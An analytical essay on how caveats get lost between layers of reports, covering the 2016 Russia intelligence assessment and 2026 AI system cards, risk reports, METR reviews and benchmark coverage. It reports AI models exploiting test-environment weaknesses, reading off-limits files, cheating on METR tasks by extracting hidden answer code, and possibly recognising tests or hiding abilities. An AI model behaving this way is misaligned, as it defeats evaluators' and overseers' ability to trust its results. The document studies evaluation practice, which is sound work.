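The Iran footnote got too little attention, but a lower layer can also give weak material more weight than it deserves. In December 2016 President Obama asked the intelligence agencies for a report on Russian interference in that year's presidential election. The CIA, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the FBI judged that President Putin wanted to undermine faith in American democracy and damage Hillary Clinton, and that he "aspired" to help Donald Trump win. They finished the most highly classified version on December 30 and published a shorter one a week later.

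The FBI also had the Steele dossier, a collection of reports alleging ties between Trump and Russia. Christopher Steele, a former British intelligence officer, had compiled it with funding from Trump's political opponents. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Russian Active Measures Campaigns and Interference in the 2016 U.S. Election* describes how a summary of it ended up in an annex.

FBI officials argued that they had to include the dossier because the president had asked for everything the agencies knew, although one of them said the bureau "didn't want to stand behind it". They also did not want to look as if they were hiding something. James Comey, the FBI director, thought that Trump should know the allegations were circulating. CIA analysts objected that nobody had verified the claims and that they knew too little about Steele's sources. But one analyst saw a reason to mention the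 dossier, since readers who had already heard of it might otherwise assume that the agencies had used it or didn't know it existed.

The FBI wanted the dossier summary in the main text, and the CIA's analysts recalled a proposal to put it in a large text box on page 4. On December 29 the two agencies' deputy directors agreed to put it in a two-page annex attached only to the most secret version. James Clapper, then the director of national intelligence, later told the committee that the dossier was not "an organic part of the assessment", but admitted that this might be a difference "without a distinction".

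The annex did state that the agencies had not used the material to reach their conclusions, and the headline of Fox News' *Newly declassified intel document noted Steele dossier claims had 'limited corroboration'* quotes another caveat. But the annex also described some of the reporting as consistent with the assessment's judgments, which a reader could easily take as mild corroboration. It did not mention who had paid for Steele's work, and the Senate committee found no evidence that the analysts knew.

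The main text also cited the annex. Under the judgment that Putin aspired to help Trump, the fourth supporting point directed readers to Annex A for "additional reporting on Russian plans and intentions", according to The Daily Signal's *How Obama Admin Turned ‘Unverifiable’ Report Into Russiagate Dynamite*. The annex included a disclaimer that the agencies had not relied on the dossier, but a reader who saw the annex listed as support would naturally think they had.

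### What the reviewers concluded

The Senate committee's staff from both parties interviewed more than 40 intelligence officers, and the committee found that the authors had not used Steele's information in the body of the assessment or to support any judgment. The CIA's *Tradecraft Review of the 2016 Intelligence Community Assessment on Russian Election Interference* (2025), which Director John Ratcliffe ordered, criticized the reference in the main text. The reviewers thought it "implicitly elevated unsubstantiated claims to the status of credible supporting evidence".

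The senators mainly asked how the analysts had reached their judgments, while the CIA's reviewers mainly asked how the analysts had presented them. The dates support the senators on the reasoning. The draft that several agencies reviewed on December 19 already contained the "aspired" judgment, and the analysts who wrote it first heard about the dossier the next day. The CIA has the better case on the presentation, and the committee's statement that nobody used the dossier in "the body" is hard to reconcile with the bullet.

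The CIA's reviewers also found that the agency's director, John Brennan, had supported including the dossier despite objections from his staff. His deputy for analysis had warned that including it in any form risked "the credibility of the entire paper". Brennan had told the Senate committee that he and others accepted an annex because Comey made a strong case.

The House Intelligence Committee's *Majority Staff Report on the Intelligence Community Assessment (ICA)* (2025) dates from Trump's first term, but the government kept it classified until July 2025. The staff had examined the raw intelligence that the assessment cited, according to the committee's *Background on Development of the 2017 HPSCI Majority Staff Report* (2025). They argued that a two-page summary in a document for the president and president-elect "misrepresented both the significance and credibility of the dossier reports"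 (quoted in The Federalist, 2025). This objection is reasonable even for an annex with a prominent disclaimer, because including material in a report for the president implies that it deserves his attention. However, only the majority party's staff wrote the report. In 2018 the committee had found that most of the assessment's judgments used proper methods but that those on Putin's strategic intentions did not.

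ODNI's *New Evidence Uncovers Obama-Directed Creation of False Intelligence Report* (2025), the government's announcement of the House report, went much further and accused the Obama administration of manufacturing an assessment it knew was false. A misplaced reference to an annex is weak evidence for that, and the CIA's reviewers had called the overall assessment "defensible" a month earlier. Democrats on the House Intelligence Committee answered that the dossier had played no role in the conclusions. That is a good reply to the claim that the analysts relied on the dossier, but it doesn't address how the bullet looked to readers.

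More than 200 officials received the most secret version, and none of these reviewers tested whether the annex made those officials more likely to believe the dossier. The damage to the assessment's reputation is clearer. The CIA's reviewers warned that skeptical readers may reject a whole analysis because of one poorly supported judgment, and critics have used the dossier to attack the rest of the assessment ever since.

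Prosecutors are now investigating Brennan's statements to Congress about the assessment. He testified in 2023 that the CIA "was not involved at all with the dossier", according to Fox News' *FBI questioning current and former CIA officials in DOJ probe*. A Republican committee chairman accused him of lying, and his lawyer has said the investigation has no "legally justifiable basis", Newsmax's *Sources* (2026) reports. In mid-September 2026 his lawyers expected charges in two investigations, according to Deese's *John Brennan likely to face prosecution in two cases* (2026), and he was due before a Florida grand jury on October 15.

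### One judgment with two confidence levels

The agencies handled their main disagreement in the Russia assessment more openly. An early draft combined Putin's three goals in one finding. Everyone at the December 19 meeting accepted high confidence for the first two, but the NSA and a few others thought there was too little evidence for the third, that he aspired to help Trump. The published key judgments therefore present that claim separately and state directly after it that the CIA and FBI had high confidence and the NSA had moderate confidence.

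A reader of the summary could see the disagreement without turning to an annex, and the Senate Intelligence Committee found that the report had justified and represented it properly. Splitting the finding also made the disagreement more precise. A single finding on all three goals would have overstated the NSA's confidence in one of them or understated everyone's confidence in the other two.

The definitions of the confidence levels in Annex H proved useful to experts. High confidence generally meant high-quality information from multiple sources, but the authors had emphasized just one secret CIA report as support for the "aspired" judgment. In 2025, the CIA reviewers used the definition to argue that the NSA's "moderate" was the better rating. The senators had earlier thought both sides reasonably justified their positions.

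Even so, readers saw the two ratings without the most important reason for the difference. The NSA was concerned partly because the evidence might support an alternative judgment, but the authors did not discuss any. They also left out some credible reporting that Putin cared less about who won. Officials could not have learned of either omission from the words "moderate confidence."

The confidence ratings also showed only some of the disagreement. Two senior leaders of the CIA's own Russia center wanted to remove the "aspired" judgment because they considered it weakly supported and unnecessary, but the agency still recorded high confidence in it. The agencies that wrote the assessment left out the Defense Intelligence Agency and the State Department's intelligence bureau, so neither could dissent. A reader who sees one disagreement in a joint report may assume there were no others.

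### Blank pages in the source book

Experts can use an annex to check a claim only if they can read the annex. The Senate committee had unusual access to the Russia assessment's sources, but it still found the FBI's support for the historical part "so redacted as to be largely meaningless". Two seven-page FBI documents each had five blank pages. Another had nine blank pages and two pages with a single excerpt each. The FBI document cited for one claim was missing from both copies of the source book, so the committee couldn't verify that claim.

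Footnote 222 caused even more confusion because the FBI gave the committee the wrong document for it in March 2017 and did not supply the right one until January 2018. The wrong document was a summary of Steele's reports, which the FBI and CIA had repeatedly said the assessment did not use, so the agencies appeared to have relied on the dossier after all. An ordinary reader could not have discovered either the apparent contradiction or its explanation.

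Secrecy also affected the people writing the assessment. Most contributors first saw the CIA report behind the "aspired" judgment at the December 19 meeting, and some analysts could read only parts of the draft, out of context. One CIA officer said of a clause in the report that "five people read it five ways". The reviewers later checked the raw intelligence and thought the authors had chosen the most plausible reading, but should have been clearer about how uncertain the source of the information about Putin's intentions was.

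The government released the annex's text in 2020, but the bullet in the main text became public only in 2025, according to emptywheel's *A Dossier Steal*, a blog post critical of the House report. In between, outsiders could read the annex's disclaimers but not the bullet that undermined them. Redactions also cover most of the Senate committee report's section on the confidence levels, so the public can read that the senators found the disagreement reasonable but can check little of the basis for that finding.

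### What can stay below the summary

Together the Iran and Russia cases suggest a test for what can be left to the lower layer. Someone reads only the upper sentence and writes down what it leads them to believe. Any information in the lower layer that would make them retract part of that belongs in the sentence or right beside it. Information that only adds detail or shows how the authors know can stay below.

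| Information | Mistaken belief without it | Where it belongs |
|---|---|---|
| Source notes in the Iran estimate | None | Below the summary |
| Exclusion of Iran's declared enrichment | Iran had stopped all work that could lead to a bomb | In the sentence |
| The NSA's moderate confidence | The agencies were equally sure | Beside the judgment |
| Warning that the agencies had not verified or used the dossier | The dossier supported the judgment | Beside every reference to the annex |

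The last row applies the test to a cross-reference. Unverified material can sit in an annex if nothing above depends on it, but citing it among the reasons for a judgment makes it look like evidence. The authors could have mentioned the annex in the introduction and included the warning there. Instead, they said in the introduction that they had excluded information from ongoing investigations, although the FBI was still investigating the dossier.

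Secrets are an exception, because the authors may be unable to print the information that would correct the reader. They can still weaken the claim without revealing the secret, for example by stating lower confidence in a judgment that rests on one source they cannot describe.

The result of the test also depends on the reader. The Iran judgments passed it for specialists but not for the public, so Treverton advises the agencies to write key judgments as if they will become public.

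## How AI evaluation reports are layered

The layers of an AI evaluation are mostly separate documents by different authors, whereas the key judgments and annexes of an intelligence estimate belong to one document, which one board approves. The bottom layer is the runs, each a record of a model attempting one task. An evaluator, who may work for the developer or an outside organization, turns many runs into scores and explains the tests in a technical report. The developer uses these results in a system card, which covers one release, or a risk report, which covers the dangers of several models over some months. Both have an executive summary. The next layer is the launch announcement, and the top layer, for most people, is a news story about it.

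A caveat in the card can get lost in the announcement, as can happen between layers of any report. It can also get lost when a developer justifies a conclusion about a new model by citing an older model's documents.

### The parts of a system card

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published on September 1, covers one model with two levels of safeguards, Fable for the public and Mythos for vetted users. The card has more than 200 pages, including a five-page table of contents.

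| Part of the card | Pages |
|---|---|
| Executive summary | 4 |
| Catastrophic risks, under Anthropic's own safety policy | 31 |
| Cybersecurity | 14 |
| Responses to harmful requests | 18 |
| Safety when the model acts as an agent | 13 |
| Alignment (whether the model behaves as its developer intends) | 49 |
| The model's own welfare | 27 |
| Capabilities | 40 |

The executive summary makes up about 2 percent of the card, a share similar to that of the key judgments in the 2007 Iran estimate. But the appendix is very short, with only the questions from the welfare interviews and a blocklist for one benchmark, because Anthropic describes its test methods in the body, beside the results. The card also has a middle layer of summaries. The conclusion about automated AI research, for example, appears in the executive summary, in a summary of findings around page 16, and in a conclusion on page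 42.

The executive summary contains a lot of bad news. In it, Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 is less honest under pressure than recent Claude models, and that an outside tester saw it exploit a weakness in its test environment to read files that were off limits. In a test of covert influence campaigns, a version without safeguards scored in the range Anthropic associates with its threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called this result inconclusive because the test used simulated targets and appeared saturated, meaning that models score too close to the maximum to be distinguished.

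Three weeks later, the summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 placed that model between Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 on the same test. The summary did not mention the threshold, so a reader would need the older card to learn that a model "slightly less capable" than Mythos 5.1 might still have a worrying score.

The judgment about weapons lost a caveat in the same way. Anthropic judged "with some uncertainty" that Mythos 5.1 could not replace the rare experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons. It then reached the same judgment about Opus 5.5, largely because the two models had similar results and shared several weaknesses. The paragraph on Opus 5.5 includes no such caveat, although a conclusion that relies so heavily on the earlier one can hardly be much more certain.

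OpenAI arranges its cards differently. *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an update from October 7, is a set of linked web pages, one for each topic, with a PDF of the whole. This makes a single test easier to find and cite, but someone who follows a link to the page on jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's safeguards) reaches a lower layer without having seen the introduction. OpenAI's cards also tend to be shorter. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT 5.5*, contrasts them with Anthropic's "giant doorstops" and calls the shorter format stingy.

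### The risk of misalignment, from announcement to limitations

Opus 5.5 has public documents at almost every level of detail, so readers can trace the assessment of its misalignment risk down through them. A misaligned model pursues aims its developer did not intend.

Anthropic's launch announcement, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), begins by reporting that Opus 5.5 had the best scores of any model so far on the company's automated behavioral audit, which tests Claude in thousands of simulated scenarios. It adds that Anthropic had broadened its alignment testing, "though it still has limits". Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) included a version of that caveat, reporting Anthropic's acknowledgment that current evaluations cannot identify every potential failure. That caveat applies to every model, so it gives readers little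 help in judging Opus 5.5.

In the executive summary of the Opus 5.5 card, Anthropic concludes that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment "remains" low, as set out in its August Risk Report. In the Mythos 5.1 card, it had rated this risk "low rather than very low" because recent incidents in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain. The Opus 5.5 summary does not explain that change, and someone who had just read about the record audit score might assume that the risk had gone down. The higher score and the less favorable rating are compatible, since a model can do better on a test while its developer trusts such tests less. The change in rating probably matters more to a regulator than the audit score.

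Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August sets out the full argument as eight numbered claims. The third is that the models are "very unlikely" to have severe and pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. Anthropic supports this with four narrower claims. It considers such misalignment "unlikely" given its experience with earlier models and its alignment assessment, and only "somewhat unlikely" given its experiments with deliberately bad training and the way it trained these models.

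The main claim is therefore firmer than any of the four that support it. This can be sound reasoning if the four are independent. Suppose the odds of hidden misalignment start at 1 to 4, or 20 percent, and each of four pieces of evidence halves them. The odds fall to

1 to (4 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2) = 1 to 64, or about 1.5 percent.

If all four are the same evidence in different forms, the odds are halved only once, to 1 to 8, or 11 percent. These numbers are invented, but the report does list a weakness that several of its claims could share. Models may recognize tests more often than Anthropic believes. If a model behaves well only when it notices a test, both the alignment assessment and the experience with earlier models would look too reassuring.

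| Layer | What it adds about misalignment | Caveat in that layer |
|---|---|---|
| Opening of the announcement | Best audit scores so far | The testing still has limits |
| Summary of the Opus 5.5 card | The risk is low | The reasons are in another report |
| Summary of the Mythos 5.1 card | The risk used to be "very low" | Incidents have made Anthropic less certain |
| Claims in the August Risk Report | Four arguments against hidden misalignment | Two of them show only that it is "somewhat unlikely" |
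| Limitations, pages 67–68 of the same report | Ways the argument could fail | Models may recognize tests or hide abilities |

The report also covers events only up to July 15 (thezvi, 2026, *Anthropic Risk Report*), and Opus 5.5 came out more than two months later. Anthropic fills such gaps with updates in its system cards. The update in the Mythos 5.1 card is about three pages long, while the August report has roughly 60 pages on this threat.

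### What outside evaluators publish

Anthropic also announced that outside organizations had tested Opus 5.5 before its release, including METR, a nonprofit that studies how capable and dangerous AI models are. The announcement mentions METR in the sentence before the audit result, so a reader could easily think METR had confirmed that Opus 5.5 was well aligned.

METR evaluated whether using Opus 5.5 would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while the company was developing the model. METR (2026) writes in its summary that it did not try to assess alignment or verify whether the model complied with any threshold in Anthropic's policies. It calls the work preliminary, and tested the model on five tasks over ten business days.

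In the card's executive summary, Anthropic reports that Opus 5.5 is far from replacing its researchers and that its internal measures show no sustained doubling of the pace of development due to AI. It adds that external testing produced findings "consistent with this determination". METR's findings can be consistent with the determination without verifying it, but the summary doesn't make that distinction. By the test from the Iran and Russia cases, METR's statement about thresholds belongs beside the sentence on external testing, because a reader who learned of it could no longer believe that METR had checked Anthropic's compliance.

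METR also explains who controlled the wording. It had an unpaid agreement with Anthropic and drafted the text. Anthropic could then review and edit it, and METR signed off on the final version. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post. In return, METR got access that the public doesn't have, including to the model's unedited reasoning. These conditions help a reader decide how much to infer from an absence of criticism, though they don't show that either company removed anything. METR put both notes at the top, before the findings.

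METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examines the risk from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. METR published the executive summary as a separate post, with a link to the full text. METR states above the summary that, except where the report notes otherwise, the companies' redactions hid nothing important to the conclusions. This partly addresses NTIA's complaint about unexplained gaps, but readers still have to trust METR's judgment of what was important.

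The International AI Safety Report 2026, written by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, also has summaries for policymakers above its full text. The report reviews published research instead of testing one product, so its lowest layer consists of other people's papers and system cards. It can point out where sources disagree, which a developer writing about its own model has less reason to do, but it can't include test details that the developer never published.

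### What companies must publish

In the Mythos 5.1 card, Anthropic says it uses one compliance framework to meet both the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI and California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53).

The EU code is voluntary, but companies can follow it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Those that sign it send the EU's AI Office a detailed report on each model that could pose systemic risks, including the reasons for releasing the model, the test results, and any available reports by outside evaluators. Companies publish a summarized version where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks, and they may remove anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. This version need only describe the results and safety measures at a high level.

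SB 53 also requires large developers to publish a summary when they release a new frontier model, covering their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Developers may redact information to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, so readers should be able to tell that something is missing. They must also keep the unredacted text for five years.

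New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Lawmakers amended it to resemble the California law, so companies can probably use much the same documents for both.

These rules make the upper layers compulsory and leave most of the lower ones to regulators or to the company's files. They do little to determine which caveats go into a summary. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and a summary that omits a caveat critical to a decision might count as one. But a company could reply that it had disclosed the caveat elsewhere. In a 2025 survey that predates SB 53, Staufer and colleagues examined 21 governance frameworks, including laws and companies' own policies, and found that most gave little guidance on how to report evaluations rigorously.

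### The missing lower layers

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, June 2026) measured how often developers and evaluators publish the details readers need to check a result. It combined public databases into a record of about 102,000 test results, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks, and displayed them in one format for researchers and another for policy readers.

They first checked whether each result came with the settings needed to repeat the test, such as the prompt's wording, the maximum answer length, and how much randomness the model was allowed. At least one of these settings was missing from 96.5 percent of the records. Where a developer and an outside party had both reported a result, the developers had supplied none of the settings and the outside parties had supplied 16.6 percent of them.

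They then checked each benchmark's documentation against their own list of what it should include. The median benchmark documented 10.7 percent of the items. Finally, they counted how many parties had reported each result. For 98.2 percent of model-benchmark pairs, only one had. Where several organizations had reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than the researchers' 5 percent threshold in 51.9 percent of cases.

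The first figure makes the problem look worse than it is, because a record missing one setting counts the same as a record missing all of them, and a missing randomness setting may barely affect the score. The researchers also drew on databases, so their records may omit settings that a developer mentions only in a long PDF. Most readers would miss those settings too, since few people would search a 200-page card for them. The disagreements between organizations come from the small minority of results that more than one party reported. These results may be unusual, because people have more reason to repeat a test when they doubt the first result.

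Most of these records also cover ordinary benchmarks in subjects such as mathematics and programming. They show that the public usually can't retrace how developers got a published score, but they don't show how well developers document their tests for dangerous abilities.

A score can lose information even when all its settings are public. Reuel and colleagues give the example "GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH". The number is the model's accuracy on the advanced part of a smaller test, MATH-500, as reported by one organization. "MATH" names a family of tests, so the short version suggests a broader result.

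Their paper also shows how easily layers become inconsistent. They describe 10 interviews and 101,843 results in the abstract, but 12 interviews and 101,955 results in the introduction. The difference doesn't affect any finding, and they probably updated one passage and forgot the other.

Staufer and colleagues graded both the long technical paper and the shorter model card for two families of models. Meta's Llama 3 paper scored 1.11 out of 2 on average, and its card 0.78. Google's Gemma 2 paper scored 0.67, and its card 0.56. In both cases the shorter document gave less context, though two pairs are too few to show a general pattern.

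### What STREAM and Audit Cards require

Two proposed standards specify what the lower layers should contain. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues designed STREAM for tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. They consulted 23 experts from governments, universities, civil society and AI companies. In McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, the requirements fall into six groups:

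- **Threat:** which danger the test concerns, an example question, and which results would indicate or rule out a dangerous ability.
- **Construction:** how many questions the test has, and who or what grades the answers.
- **Elicitation:** which version of the model the evaluators tested, which safeguards were active, and how hard they tried to get its best performance.
- **Results:** average or maximum scores, the number of runs, and a measure of uncertainty.
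- **Comparison:** how well people do on the same test, or why no human comparison is possible.
- **Interpretation:** how the evidence supports the conclusion, what would prove it wrong, how much time staff had to study the results before release, and any notable disagreements about them.

The last item is the closest thing in AI evaluation to the dissents in an intelligence estimate. A company that followed it would report when some of its experts interpreted the results differently, but the company could decide which disagreements were notable enough to include.

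The question about safeguards matters because a low score could mean that the model lacks the ability, that the testers used poor prompts, or that the safeguards made it refuse. Only the first explanation is reassuring if someone later finds a way around the safeguards.

Staufer and colleagues propose Audit Cards, which focus more on the people who did the testing. Under their proposal, evaluators should justify their methods and state their assumptions and the limits of their results. They should also report who they are, what they tested, how they tested it, what access and resources they had, how the company chose and paid them, and who reviewed their work. Finally, they should state when a result will become out of date, for example after the developer retrains the model.

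The two standards would reveal different problems in METR's evaluation of Opus 5.5. Audit Cards would require the report to disclose METR's ten days of access and its unpaid agreement. A standard like STREAM, extended to AI research, would call for the number of runs METR made on each of the five tasks.

Neither a STREAM grade nor an Audit Card score reflects how good a test is or which layer of the report contains a caveat. The required contents of an Audit Card include an executive summary for non-technical readers, but this requirement cannot ensure that the summary includes the right caveats.

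*EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025), a separate proposal despite the similar name, calls for a report short enough to compare models at a glance. In the paper's completed template for Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, the safety section contains only "N.A." Readers can see this gap because the template has a fixed place for safety results, but it would be hard to notice in a report whose writers choose their own headings.

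### When conclusions outrun the tests

McCaslin and colleagues argue that AI developers often present their reports in the style of scientific papers but leave out basic details that would let others check them. They give the example of OpenAI testing its o3 model on a public biology benchmark after replacing the multiple-choice questions with open-ended ones to make the test harder and more realistic. Outsiders can't interpret the new scores without a full description of the changes, even though the changes may well have improved the test.

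Sometimes the tests can no longer support any conclusion. In *Claude Opus 5*, a commentary on the system card for an earlier model, thezvi complains that Anthropic's tests of autonomy are "fully saturated" and that the company is "going on vibes". "Vibes" is a harsh word for expert judgment, which intelligence analysts also rely on, and Anthropic doesn't hide that it relies on judgment. The contents of the Mythos 5.1 card include a section on the model's "qualitative shortcomings" compared with human researchers, along with several measures of how much AI has sped up research. But analysts have to state how confident they are in a judgment, and a company that replaces a test that no longer works with its staff's opinion should do the same.

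Developers have good reasons to withhold some details. A list of the exact steps a model can help with in making a virus would be useful to would-be attackers. Published test questions can end up in the training data of later models, which ruins the test. Companies also have trade secrets to protect. McCaslin and colleagues note that staff often write these reports under intense commercial pressure, so some omissions may be oversights.

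However, most of the missing details would not be dangerous to publish. Knowing the number of questions in a test, the number of runs, or how often two graders agreed would not enable anyone to build a weapon. For details that are dangerous, McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the developer show them to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and print that body's statement in the report. Readers then know that someone outside the company has seen the missing material.

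### What outside reviewers can check

METR has done something similar for Anthropic's risk reports, starting with a 2025 pilot report in which Anthropic argued that the risk of sabotage by its models was "very low but not negligible". For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR drafts with and without redactions, so METR could see what the public version left out.

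In 2026 METR reviewed two successive versions of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers the second version, found that Anthropic had generally represented its evidence clearly, though some places needed more analysis.

METR's next review was much more critical. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic had argued that the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research in any field was very low. METR (2026) concluded in May that the report did not adequately support this. Part of Anthropic's evidence was a survey of how its staff used the model, which METR thought had too few participants, overly coarse answer options, and badly framed questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". And it had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before it could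 fully automate it.

METR wrote that it would probably disagree with the conclusion if it had only the report's evidence. But it agreed because of evidence that had emerged since Opus 4.6's release, including METR's own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any important field. So the conclusion was probably right, but Anthropic had published it without adequate support. The later evidence can't show that the release was a careful decision, since some of it existed only because Anthropic had already released the model.

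Only this sort of review is likely to find an error like the miscounted answer. A reader of the public report would see a total and have no reason to question it. METR could compare the total with other material and judge whether the argument held together, but it was harder for METR to discover what Anthropic had never written down or had not shared. A reviewer who starts with the developer's argument may also overlook a danger that the developer left out, although METR did notice one here.

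METR expected Anthropic to correct the February report, so it published one review of the original text and another that took the expected changes into account. It recommends the original. Someone who read only the corrected report would not know that Anthropic had first reached the same conclusion on weaker grounds.

These reviews are not automatic. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can request an outside review of a risk report. According to thezvi's commentary, the Trust had not requested one for the August report, which Anthropic cites for its "low" rating of Opus 5.5. The report does contain a review of its misalignment section by Claude, one of the models whose risks it assesses.

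## Three AI test results, from measurement to headline

Public documents make it possible to trace three 2026 AI test results from measurement to headline. The results concern how long a task GPT-5.6 Sol can complete, how well GPT-6 Astra plays unfamiliar games, and whether language models help beginners in a biology laboratory.

### What a time horizon measures

METR rates AI models by the length of the tasks they can complete. It estimates how long each software task in its collection would take a skilled person, then has the model attempt the tasks. The model's 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that this isn't how long the model can keep running. A model might take ten minutes to finish a task that would take a person two hours.

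To find the horizon, METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from nearly 100 percent success on very short tasks toward zero on very long ones. One way to write it is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ),

where t is the time a skilled person needs, h is the 50 percent horizon, and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the result is 1/2.

On METR's original tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50 percent horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, or 289 minutes. Its 80 percent horizon was only 27 minutes. Both figures fit one curve with a k of about 0.58:

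1 / (1 + (27/289)^0.58) ≈ 0.80.

On this curve, the odds of success fall by about a third each time the task doubles in length. They are 4 to 1 at 27 minutes, 2.7 to 1 at 54 minutes, 1.8 to 1 at 108 minutes, 1.2 to 1 at 216 minutes and even at 289 minutes.

A headline writer could choose either horizon. "Claude can do five-hour tasks" suggests a reliability the model doesn't have, since it fails about half of them. "Claude can do half-hour tasks" understates what the model can do, since the same curve predicts success on about 43 percent of eight-hour tasks. A manager couldn't tell from either headline whether the model has an even chance on each five-hour task or always solves half of them and never the other half. The curve fits both cases, but the model would be far more useful in the second to a manager who could identify the tasks it always solves.

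### GPT-5.6 Sol and its cheating

In June 2026 METR tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a newer version of its tasks, but the model kept cheating by exploiting bugs in the test environment and using strategies that the tasks prohibited. In one task it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR normally counts such attempts as failures, but this time it also reported the results under two other rules.

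| How METR counted the cheating | 50 percent time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

None of the three rules is clearly right. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure may underestimate the model's ability, because the model might also have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as a success credits the model with a skill it didn't show. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks, and the upper end of the resulting interval is more than five years of full-time work. METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement.

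Journalists kept this caveat, probably because it was the news. It appears in the headlines of eWeek's article and Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. R&D World gave all three estimates and the interval around the 71-hour estimate. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* gave the range from 11.3 to over 270 hours and reported METR's doubts about it.

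But a less prominent caveat got lost. METR had detected more cheating in Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated in the same test setup, and it warned that the prompts and task wording could affect the rate. In The Decoder's full headline, Sol cheats "more than any model before it", which also covers models METR never tested. A company choosing between Sol and a rival might care more about which models the comparison covers than about the time horizon.

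A one-line summary of METR's result has to leave out most of these details. "GPT-5.6 Sol has a time horizon of 11.3 hours" follows METR's usual scoring rule but omits that METR doesn't trust the number. The two ends of "between 11 and 270 hours" come from different scoring rules, and the upper one is only a minimum, but a reader could mistake the range for a margin of error. "Testers couldn't measure it" is closer, but a reader might conclude that the model was too capable for the test. METR believed that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores OpenAI had supplied.

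An accurate line would be "METR could not reliably measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon because the model cheated, but doubts that it is far ahead of other models." This version contains no number, so nobody can repeat one without its caveat.

### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. The ARC Prize Foundation designed it to measure how well an AI model learns something unfamiliar. The score compares how many actions the model and human players need, so it isn't just the share of games the model solves.

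A model needs a harness to play these games, which is software that passes it the state of the game, carries out its moves and determines what it can remember. ARC Prize's standard harness gives every company's model the same basic interface. The model can keep notes, but it loses its private reasoning after each move.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) argued that this harness handicapped the company's models. GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again on every turn, and it could no longer see its oldest moves once the record grew too long. OpenAI turned on two settings it uses in its own products. One retains the model's reasoning, and the other, called compaction, summarizes a long history instead of cutting off the beginning. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent.

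ARC Prize tested Astra both ways for the model's launch on September 3. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7 percent with the standard harness and 99.9 percent with a "Provider Adapter" harness, which uses OpenAI's own context management. With the adapter, Astra scored 96.7 percent even with its reasoning effort set to "none", far above its best score with the standard harness.

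Someone comparing Astra with a rival needs the 62.7 percent score, because the standard harness is the same for all models. A customer may learn more from the 99.9 percent score, because OpenAI's products also let the model keep its reasoning.

However, the launch post, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, mentions only the higher score. It appears in the opening paragraph and in a table, next to 7.8 percent for Sol. A footnote explains that Astra used OpenAI's harness, "which changes two settings", but not that Sol's score came from the standard harness. OpenAI's experiment in July had shown that the same settings roughly tripled Sol's score on the public games, so the table exaggerates the difference between the models.

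The comparison spread to the press. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that the outlet's launch coverage compared 99.9 percent with 7.8 percent without mentioning the harness. TNW now gives 62.7 against 7.8 as the fair comparison, but its new headline overcorrects, because the harness can't explain why Astra scored eight times as much as Sol with the standard harness.

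Other journalists kept the condition. Buntz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*, reported both results in a 12-word headline. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* warned that the 99.9 percent score needs a caveat every time someone quotes it. Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, reported 98.6 percent and immediately added that the score depended on OpenAI's harness.

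| Account | Score given first | Where the reader learns about the harness |
|---|---|---|
| ARC Prize | 62.7% | In the same sentence |
| OpenAI | 99.9% | In a footnote |
| Buntz | 62.7% | In the headline |
| Franzen | 98.6% | Directly after the score |
| Business Standard | 99.9% | In the next paragraph |
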